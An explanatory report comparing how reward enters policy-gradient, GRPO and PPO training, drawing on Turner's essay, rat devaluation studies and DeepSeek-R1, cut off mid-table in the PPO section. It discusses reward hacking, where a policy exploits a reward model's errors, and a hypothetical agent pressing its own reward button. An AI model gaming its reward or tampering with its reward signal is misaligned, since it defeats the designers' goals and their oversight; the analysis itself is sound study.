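# Where reward becomes an explicit target: policy gradients, critics, Q-learning and planning compared

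## What reward does in training, and the questions asked of each system

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and the training process returns a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used these methods to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and, more recently, to finish training large language models.

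Whether a reinforcement learning agent can be described as trying to get reward depends largely on where reward, or an estimate of it, enters the agent's computation. For most systems, one can find this out by reading the algorithm. Some systems compute an estimate of reward and pick the action that scores highest on it, so the description looks close to literal for them. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), applies it without hedging, calling the maximization of total reward over the long run the agent's "sole objective". In 2022 Alex Turner, who had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued that the description is wrong for a large class of trained systems, because reward changes the agent but the agent need not aim at it.

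### The vocabulary

At each time step the agent observes a state (a board position, a camera image, the text so far), chooses an action and receives a reward. Designers choose the rule that produces the reward. Sutton and Barto's examples include −1 for every step a robot spends inside a maze, +1 for each empty can a recycling robot collects and, for chess, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They advise against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for captures may find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

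A single reward covers a single moment, and most decisions matter for what comes later. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

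The policy is the function that maps a state to a probability for each available action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and training consists of adjusting them. The policy determines how the agent behaves, and other components affect behaviour only by changing the policy or forming part of it.

Two further functions predict return. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy. A Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Reward and value are easy to confuse, and Bista (2026), in another textbook titled *Reinforcement Learning*, lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls. A state can give no reward and still have a high value because rewarding states tend to follow it. These definitions describe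 exact quantities, but a working system has only estimates learned from limited experience, which can be badly wrong for actions the agent has never tried.

A world model predicts the next state, and often the next reward, after an action. Chess programs get their model from the rules of the game, but other systems have to learn one. Methods that use a world model are called model-based, and methods that learn only from trial and error are called model-free. Sutton and Barto distinguish two uses of a model. In background planning, the system uses simulated experience to improve its policy or value estimates well before it needs them. In decision-time planning, the system simulates the consequences of the actions available in its current state, picks an action, and starts planning afresh at the next state.

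Decision-time planning happens at run time, when the system chooses actions, rather than during training, when an algorithm updates the system's weights. The two can alternate within a second, as in a robot that learns while it walks, but they are separate computations, and reward can play a part in one and not the other.

### Reward as a multiplier

REINFORCE, the oldest of the policy-gradient methods, shows the separation most plainly. The agent plays through an episode, say one game, with its current policy. The algorithm then goes back over each action and works out the return that followed it. Finally it changes the policy's weights θ according to

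$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action the agent just took more probable in that state. The return $G_t$ sets how far to move, and a negative return reverses the direction. The constant α is a small step size.

In this formula, reward multiplies a change to the weights. It is not an input to the policy, and the rule does not require the policy to predict it. Removing the reward after training, without changing the weights, would leave the policy's probabilities the same. Sutton and Barto call a number in this role a reinforcement signal. They note that it is the same as the reward in some algorithms but includes other terms in most.

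### Turner's argument

Turner made his case in an online essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Its central term is "reward optimizer", which means an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In his example, a person out for pizza who was a reward optimizer would choose the brain's reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. Because the definition concerns only choices, an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it.

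He claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. He also claims that reward should not be read as a statement of how good outcomes are, because its actual effect is to shape the network. The second claim follows fairly directly from update rules like the one above, at least as a description of the mechanism. The first is a prediction, and he argues for it in steps.

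When the taste of pizza triggers reward, the brain's credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were about friends, the way to the shop and getting out a wallet. If someone had walked in thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would be strengthened too. Turner accepts that this is one way to become a reward optimizer, but he denies that reward creates the thought in the first place.

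Turner then considers a robot that a human trains by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. At some point the robot learns what the button does. Turner proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and asking again why the robot would press the button. Pressing it would make the robot more disposed to press it in future. But training has strengthened decisions about trash, and has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of being updated, so knowing what the button does doesn't by itself give the robot a motive to press it.

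Some theorems seem to contradict this view, but Turner argues that real agents do not meet their conditions. The theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest possible return. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to its neighbours, so a large reward anywhere eventually alters choices far away. Turner observes that if such a guarantee held for people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on another continent would draw everyone to it. His reason for rejecting the guarantee for real agents is that one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and a sensible agent does not explore that way.

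This step matters because it makes the conclusion depend on which actions the agent tries while it is still learning. Turner considers a robot that bumps the button by accident early in training, and he does not dispute that credit assignment would then make it press the button more. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model the effect that pressing it would have on itself.

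Turner rejects the common objection that training selects for policies that collect high reward and should therefore yield policies that aim at reward. He replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. He adds that training selects equally for anything that accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is also the only red object in the room, training selects just as much for reaching red objects. These replies show only that the inference is invalid, which is all Turner claims, and its conclusion could still be true. He expects agents to leave the button alone because an agent that already cares about clean rooms will foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about, and so will avoid it. This assumes that the agent is fairly reflective and acquired its goals before it encountered the button.

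It was unclear at first how widely this applied. In the original text, Turner wrote that he had started from model-free methods and considered a few model-based ones. He thought the key lessons applied generally, though the choice of algorithm might affect his prediction about what agents value. He exempted AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent, from the start. In November 2022 he withdrew the wording that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which he said is not true in general. He wrote instead that training uses reward to make certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added a note at the top saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. He has since revised other parts. This report uses "the reinforcer argument" for the core claim that reward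 strengthens the computations that led to it and does not thereby become the agent's goal. Under the 2023 note, the argument does not cover agents that choose by comparing Q-values or agents that plan.

### Three meanings of "maximizes reward"

People on both sides of this dispute say that a system "maximizes reward", and they do not always mean the same thing.

People who say that reinforcement learning maximizes reward sometimes mean that the designer's training procedure raises reward. Sutton and Barto show that the average REINFORCE update points in a direction that improves expected return, so with small enough steps the policy's return tends to rise. This description of training holds, at least roughly, for nearly every successful use of reinforcement learning, but it leaves open how the finished policy chooses an action.

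Sometimes they mean that the agent chooses by taking a maximum over an estimate of reward. At run time the program predicts the return of each available action and executes the one with the highest prediction. If a programmer wrote that operation, anyone can read it in the code, but finding an equivalent that a network may have learned by itself is a research problem.

Sometimes they mean that the agent's goal is the reward signal itself, which makes it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Evidence for this has to come from cases where getting reward and doing the task require different actions.

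A system can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. Suppose a robot always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but its predictor was trained only on tidy and untidy rooms and happens to predict zero reward for pressing the button. The robot maximizes an estimate of reward and leaves the button alone. A policy that estimates nothing might press the button by chance in training and have the habit strengthened until it pressed every time. If it kept pressing when the alternative was a finished task without reward, Turner's definition would count it as a reward optimizer, though it never computes a maximum.

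### Four questions

Since the meanings separate like this, it helps to put the same questions to every system:

1. Does it compute an estimate of reward or return at run time?
2. Does its choice take a maximum over that estimate?
3. What corrects the estimate when it is wrong?
4. Does the system pass the revaluation test?

The first two questions are separate because a system can compute an estimate and make no use of it in choosing.

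The third question matters because taking a maximum selects the highest estimate, whether or not it is accurate. If one action in a hundred is overrated, the maximum will tend to fall on that action. In some systems the agent then takes the action, receives less reward than estimated and lowers the estimate. In others a search looks far enough ahead to replace the estimate with an actual result. Sutton and Barto note that a search with a perfect model that runs to the end of the episode removes the effect of an imperfect value function. In still other systems the designers have frozen the estimate, so nothing corrects it at run time.

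The fourth question needs a longer explanation, since the test comes from experiments on rats.

### The revaluation test

Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, the principle that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the response that preceded the reward. This closely resembles the reinforcer argument. On Thorndike's account, a rat presses a lever for food because food has followed pressing in the past, and it need not have the food as a goal. Alternatively, the rat may press because it expects food and currently wants it. In ordinary training, the two accounts predict the same behaviour.

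Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate them. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and also received a second kind that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the control group an aversion to the other food. In versions of this procedure, experimenters create the aversion while the lever is out of the chamber, by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness itself does not explain the difference.

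The rats had never felt sick as a consequence of pressing, so the law of effect does not predict that they would press less. The lever also delivered nothing during the test, so they could not learn the new value of pressing by trying it. They must have pressed less because they combined what they already knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Sutton and Barto report that psychologists widely accept this explanation, in which the rats plan with a model, but that some have argued that model-free processes can produce the same result.

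Rats do not always press less for a reward that has lost its value. In a 1982 experiment, which Sutton and Barto also describe, Adams trained some rats to 100 rewarded presses and others to 500 before making the food pellets aversive. The first group then pressed much less, while the second kept pressing for food it no longer wanted, if anything slightly more vigorously. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on the current value of its outcome, and a habit if it persists regardless of that value.

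Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that earned food only while a 30-second tone was on. They stayed goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures produce a habit in about 360. Food had been available in only half of the tones. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit did form. Bouton attributes this to the animals paying less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. He also reviews evidence that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed behaviour. A single result on the test therefore applies only to one behaviour under one training history, and the same animal could give the opposite result on another day.

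Laboratories now often use satiety instead of illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to a flavoured drink before a session of unrewarded lever-pressing. The drink was the flavour it had worked for on one day and a different flavour on another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

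For a machine, the test is to change what is rewarded, allow no further training, and see whether the choices change. Sutton and Barto give the example of a maze with two successive turns and four end boxes worth 0, 4, 2 and 3. Going left and then right leads to the 4. The reward in that box is then cut to 1, and the agent finds this out by being placed directly in the box, without running the maze. An agent that plans with a model of the maze and its rewards changes one number in the model and goes right twice, for a reward of 3. An agent that stored a fixed policy or a table of action values keeps going left until it has run the maze again, possibly many times, and learned from the lower reward.

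The planner can pass because it keeps reward information in a separate component, so one new fact about a box is enough to change its choice. A fixed policy has no such component. The test therefore measures how directly a choice depends on what the system currently registers as rewarding. It does not measure whether the system wants the reward signal, since the rats that passed gave every sign of caring about food. Failing the test does not rule out maximization either, because the agent with the table of action values picks the highest value on every turn, even though those values are out of date.

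### An agent with a button

A small example lets us compare very different systems on the same choice. In each episode, an agent chooses one of three options and then the episode ends, so reward and return are the same number.

| Action | Reward | Probability under the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | 1 | 60% |
| Wait | 0 | 39% |
| Press its own reward button | 10 | 1% |

The agent has never pressed the button. If it did, the training process would record a reward of 10, which the designer, who wanted a tidy room, would regard as a malfunction. The starting policy has an expected reward of 0.7 per decision. Always tidying would bring 1 per decision, and always pressing would bring 10.

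The agent has no experience of pressing the button, so any estimate it has of the button's reward must come from generalizing from other actions, a model of how the button works, or a default value chosen by the designer. Turner's criterion also needs a variant of the table in which tidying gives no reward. Tidying gives a reward of 1 here, so a preference for 10 over 1 does not yet put reward in conflict with the task.

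## DeepSeek-R1: policy gradients without a critic

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and learned much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning. A program checked its final answers, and a policy-gradient method adjusted its weights to make answers like the successful ones more likely. The method uses no Q-function, world model or critic (a value function that helps train a policy). R1 is therefore a fairly clean case for the reinforcer argument, since reward can enter its training in only one place.

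### Where the update rule comes from

Suppose a policy with weights θ produces a whole episode τ, such as a game or a written answer, with probability P(τ | θ), and the training process gives that episode a total reward R(τ). The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)$$

To raise J, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on θ. The reward of a given episode is a fixed number, so differentiation leaves it alone. No computer can sum over every possible episode, but the identity ∇P = P ∇ ln P turns the sum into an average over episodes that the policy itself produces:

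$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln P(\tau \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln P(\tau \mid \theta)\big]$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ:

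$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)\Big]$$

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return from step t onwards can replace the total reward. The result is REINFORCE, written here without discounting.

In practice the program estimates this average by running the policy and recording what happens. For each recorded action, it needs the reward as a number, but not the rule that produced the number. It also does not need the rewards that other actions would have brought, because actions the policy did not take add nothing to the estimate.

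*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced R1's training method, expresses several ways of training a language model in one common form. Each method multiplies the same gradient of log-probability by a number called the gradient coefficient. For supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, the coefficient is always 1. If the model instead learns from its own answers with the wrong ones filtered out, the coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Reinforcement learning allows larger, smaller and negative values.

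This comparison with imitation gives the reinforcer argument some support, since nobody thinks that training a network by imitation, with a coefficient of 1, makes it aim at the number 1. But the comparison is limited. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on which outputs the checker accepts, so a network that learned to predict it might earn more reward.

### Subtracting a baseline

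Raw rewards make a noisy training signal. If every outcome pays between 100 and 101, REINFORCE gives every sampled action a large push upwards, and the small differences that matter take a long time to show. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action taken. The expected gradient stays the same, because the part that involves the baseline averages to zero:

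$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \ln \pi(A)\big] = b \sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Adding 1,000 to the reward of every possible outcome would therefore leave the expected update unchanged. Subtracting the baseline gives an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the baseline for that state.

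### The button under REINFORCE

The agent with three options (tidy for a reward of 1, wait for 0, press its own reward button for 10) is small enough to solve by hand. Let the policy hold one adjustable score per action, and let it turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The gradient of the log-probability then has a simple form. For the action taken, it is 1 minus that action's probability, and for each of the others it is minus that action's probability. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, a single decision has these effects on the starting policy:

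| Action taken | Reward | Tidy afterwards | Wait afterwards | Press afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 61.9% | 37.2% | 0.99% |
| Wait | 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Press | 10 | 53.1% | 42.6% | 4.3% |

Rewarding "tidy" once lowers the probability of pressing the button from 1% to about 0.99%. It falls because tidying becomes more likely, not because the update assesses the button. A single press from the starting policy, however, more than quadruples the probability of pressing again.

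Under the starting policy, each decision raises the button's score by 0.0093 on average. The 1% of decisions in which the agent presses contribute +0.0099 to that average, and the decisions in which it tidies contribute −0.0006. The true gradient therefore points towards the button, but the upward part comes entirely from presses, so an agent that never presses receives only the small downward part. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average. With b = 0.7, the expected reward of the starting policy, the three rewards become weights of 0.3, −0.7 and 9.3, and the average change in the button's score is still 0.0093.

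This is why an untried action gets no credit for the reward it would have earned. The training process would record the reward of 10 only after the agent pressed the button. Even if the network encoded the fact that pressing the button earns 10, REINFORCE has no term through which that fact could raise the button's score. In a large network, an untried action can still become more probable because all actions share the same weights. An agent rewarded for pressing lift buttons might well start to press other buttons, but the size of the reward for pressing those other buttons would not affect this.

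The protection is also weaker than it may sound. If the probability of pressing stayed at 1%, the agent would have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without a press, and about a 5% chance of getting through 300. Four consecutive presses would raise the probability from 1% to 4.3%, then 16%, 40% and 62%. The agent would develop a strong habit of pressing without ever predicting reward. Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach early in training addresses this problem.

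### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which takes its baseline from other answers to the same question. PPO, which most language-model developers had used before, gets its baseline from a trained critic, usually a network about as large as the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as very similar to PPO but says it uses less memory because it doesn't have to store a critic.

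Before R1, DeepSeek used GRPO to train a preliminary model, R1-Zero. In each training step, the current policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A program then scores every answer by fixed rules. For mathematics, it gives 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming contests, it runs the code against test cases. The model also receives an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags.

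Next, the training program converts the rewards within each group of G answers into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more probable and the other three less so. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.87. No single answer in a group of that size can get more, however large its raw reward, so a button that gives a reward of 1,000 would get hardly more credit than one that gives 10.

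If all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, so the model learns nothing about the task from that group. This happens whether all sixteen answers are correct or all sixteen are wrong. The standard deviation is also zero, and programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.

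In the original version of GRPO, every token (a word or word fragment) in an answer receives the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a page of reasoning that leads nowhere, GRPO reinforces that page along with the rest. Over many samples, this effect should tend to cancel out because such detours also appear in wrong answers, but any single update still reinforces whatever steps a correct answer contained.

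Including the answer being scored in the group mean is harmless, even though a baseline normally must not depend on the action. It only shrinks each difference by a fixed factor, 15/16 for a group of 16. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the direction of training, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

Two further parts of the objective keep training stable. For each question the training program maximizes

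$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

ρ is the probability of the answer under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The two sets of weights differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the weights after each batch, so later batches came from a slightly outdated policy. When the weights are identical, ρ equals 1 and the gradient of the first term is the advantage times the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is REINFORCE with a baseline.

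Clipping removes the incentive to keep changing a probability that has already moved far in the favoured direction. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself, DeepSeek set ε to 10. This made the clip very loose, because the ratio of new to old probability had an upper limit of 11 and a lower limit of −9, which it could never reach. DeepSeek found that a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability.

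The last term, which does not include the reward, is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. DeepSeek weighted the penalty by only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slows the drift but sets no fixed limit on how far the model can end up from where it started.

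### What the training produced

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers grew longer throughout training, and both performance and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

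The model also began to check its own work. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Nobody had rewarded checking directly. Presumably answers in which the model checked its work were correct more often, so the updates made checking more likely.

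This kind of reinforcement needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a problem on 15.6% of attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 93% of the time. At one success in 10,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups would contain no successes. DeepSeek's researchers credit the base model for much of R1-Zero's success. Its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and they think this let it produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from.

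An earlier experiment in *DeepSeekMath* fits that account. GRPO training made a 7-billion-weight model's majority answer across several samples correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. The training seemed to make good answers more frequent without adding new ones. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that its narrow choice of questions and simple sampling method may be the cause, so the result may not carry over to R1-Zero's much longer run.

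R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on several thousand conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 selected examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first fine-tuning and recovered to 79.8% by the end. The larger gains were in general usefulness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, the score rose from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for R1. DeepSeek estimated the computing cost of this training at $294,000, not including the base model.

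The second round of reinforcement learning added reward models, which are networks trained to predict a reward, in this case for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek had avoided them for reasoning tasks because large-scale training tends to exploit their errors, and it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In one experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming problems fell, which developers call reward hacking. The update rule is enough to explain this, although it can look like evidence that the policy wants reward. Some answers happened to score higher than they deserved, and GRPO made such answers more frequent.

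### What R1 computes when it answers

At run time, R1 samples each token from the policy's probabilities. It has no separate component that estimates reward, so it takes no maximum over such estimates and has none for later experience to correct. R1-Zero reached 86.7% on the AIME when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and kept the most common one, but that procedure uses no reward either.

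In R1-Zero's training, a separate program scored the model's attempts, and the only estimate was the group's average score. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) could mislead on this point, because it describes GRPO as a technique in which the model scored its own attempts using estimates.

R1 necessarily fails the revaluation test because the checker that scored its answers in training is not part of the released model. If DeepSeek reversed the checker, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0, but did no further training, R1 would give every answer with the same probability as before. R1 might respond differently if a user described the new scoring rule in a prompt, but it would be reacting to a new input, not to a change in what the training process rewards.

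GRPO doesn't require the network to predict whether an answer will pass the checker, but a network of this size could have learned to do so internally. R1's habit of verifying its work doesn't show whether it did, because correct answers and rewarded answers were nearly always the same in training.

Researchers were still using critic-free training widely in 2026. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a language model on the game of Go, calls GRPO "a widely used RL method", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies it to mathematics with software tools but omits the KL penalty. These research papers are weak evidence of how the largest companies train their flagship models.

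### Is this still ascent on expected reward?

REINFORCE was derived by finding the direction that increases expected reward. A critic of Turner can fairly object that millions of steps in that direction produce a policy optimized for reward, wherever reward appears in the formula. The button example gives this objection some force, because if the training program could compute the exact gradient over all three actions, the probability of pressing the button would rise from the first step, and the agent would end up pressing it almost every time.

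One can reply that this describes how R1 was trained and leaves open what it computes when it chooses a token. That is correct, but it gives no reason to expect good behaviour from a policy that had the chance to sample the button during training.

The objection's premise is also only roughly true for GRPO. If the groups are large, the rewards are 0 or 1, and we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation turns the update into the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the model's success rate on the question. Following this gradient still raises p, but it is not the gradient of the expected reward, which is p itself.

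Methods that discount later rewards have a more serious problem. The correct gradient of the discounted return multiplies the term for step t by an extra factor of γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, an action at step 50 gets about 0.5% of the weight of the first action. Most implementations leave this factor out. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update direction need not be the gradient of any function.

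Their counterexample has two decisions in a row, each with its own weight, and pays 1 only if the agent chooses the first option both times. Write σ(θ) for the probability of choosing that option and σ′ for its slope. Without the extra factor, the expected updates to the two weights are

$$F_1 = \gamma\, \sigma'(\theta_1)\, \sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\, \sigma'(\theta_2)$$

If F₁ and F₂ were slopes of a single smooth function, F₁ would change with θ₂ at the same rate as F₂ changes with θ₁. The first rate is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and the second is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), so they differ whenever γ is below 1.

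A second example shows that this can do damage. An agent must use the same policy at two successive steps. Option A gives a reward of 1 at the first step. At the second step it gives −2, followed by a later reward of 100. Option B gives the same rewards with the signs reversed. Always choosing A is best with or without discounting. With γ = 0, however, the update weights each choice only by its immediate reward. A looks better by 2 at the first step, but B looks better by 4 at the second, so training drives the policy towards always choosing B. This gives a total of −99, the worst result available.

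Nota and Thomas also reviewed eight popular algorithms and found that all of them omit the factor, though only one of the eight papers acknowledged it. In an October 2026 revision, they stated the theorem's limits more carefully. It does not apply when γ is 1 or when an episode has a single step, and PPO's objective for a fixed batch of data can still have a true gradient. The theorem also does not apply to R1, because DeepSeek's objective has no discount. An update can also raise an objective without being its gradient. These methods often work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reasons an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. For methods that use this update, "ascent on expected reward" describes even the training procedure only approximately.

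## PPO: a critic that steers training and is then discarded

R1-Zero learned without any network that predicted reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds such a network, called the critic, and the training program uses its predictions to set how strongly each action is reinforced. Turner's 2023 note counts PPO among the methods that the reinforcer argument covers, even though the resulting policy might be expected to pursue whatever the critic rates highly. Whether the argument does cover PPO depends on how the critic's predictions change the policy's weights and how much of those predictions remains in the finished system.

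### Four networks

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2022, made PPO the usual way to train language models on human preferences. Such a training run holds four networks in memory. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The reward model takes a question and a finished answer and outputs a score. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on people's rankings of alternative answers and then froze it. The critic takes a question and an unfinished answer and predicts the reward that the finished answer will get.

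Developers often start the critic as a copy of the initial policy or the reward model, replacing the layer that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single number (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024, *VinePPO*). For a language model with 7 billion weights, *VinePPO* puts the critic's memory use at 112 GB, including what its optimizer needs.

The reward model and the critic both output a number for a piece of text. The reward model supplies the reward and stays fixed, while the critic keeps learning throughout the run, and what it should predict depends on the current policy. For example, the same half-written proof should get a higher value once the policy gets better at finishing proofs. When a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, as in R1-Zero's mathematics training, the correct value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the policy will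 complete it correctly.

The training program also charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. It usually does this at every token, so that the reward for token t is

$$r_t = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A_t \mid S_t)} \quad (+\,R \text{ at the last token})$$

where R is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a word a probability of 80% and the reference model gives it 50%, then β = 0.1 makes the penalty about 0.047. A word that the policy has made less likely than the reference model earns a small bonus. Over a whole answer the logarithms add up to the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for that answer, and the average of this sum is the KL divergence. GRPO keeps its KL penalty in a separate term of the objective. Here the penalty is part of the reward, so the critic learns to predict it as well.

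The penalty also limits reward hacking, which DeepSeek ran into with its helpfulness model. Training doesn't correct a frozen reward model's errors, but the penalty offsets some of the reward the policy gains by moving far towards answers that exploit them.

### From predictions to advantages

PPO needs an advantage for every token. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction, V, when the policy writes a token:

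$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

This number is positive if the outlook after the token, plus any reward it brought, is better than the outlook before it. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next value is zero. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, adds up these changes from token t to the end of the answer and gives later ones less weight:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

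The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. Language-model developers usually set γ to 1, so λ alone determines how quickly the weights shrink.

With λ = 1, every intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so these predictions cancel. The advantage becomes the reward received from token t onwards, minus V(Sₜ). The critic then serves only as a baseline, which leaves the expected update unchanged. With λ = 0, only the first term remains, so the advantage of a token in the middle of an answer depends on the critic's next prediction, not on the reward the answer later earned.

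Bootstrapping means using a prediction in place of rewards not yet received. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes λ as a measure of reliance on the critic. More bootstrapping usually makes the estimates less noisy, but it lets the critic's errors affect the direction of the update.

### A four-word answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy answers "The capital is Canberra" on one attempt and "The capital is Sydney" on another. The first answer earns 1 and the second earns 0. Treat each word as one token, leave out the KL penalty, and let the critic's predictions before the four words be 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. These values are invented. They are the same for both answers because the critic sees only the text so far. GAE then gives these advantages:

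| Word | Prediction before it | Canberra, λ = 1 | Canberra, λ = 0.95 | Canberra, λ = 0 | Sydney, λ = 1 | Sydney, λ = 0.95 | Sydney, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.39 | 0.3 |
| capital | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.73 | −0.2 |
| is | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.56 | 0.3 |
| Canberra / Sydney | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

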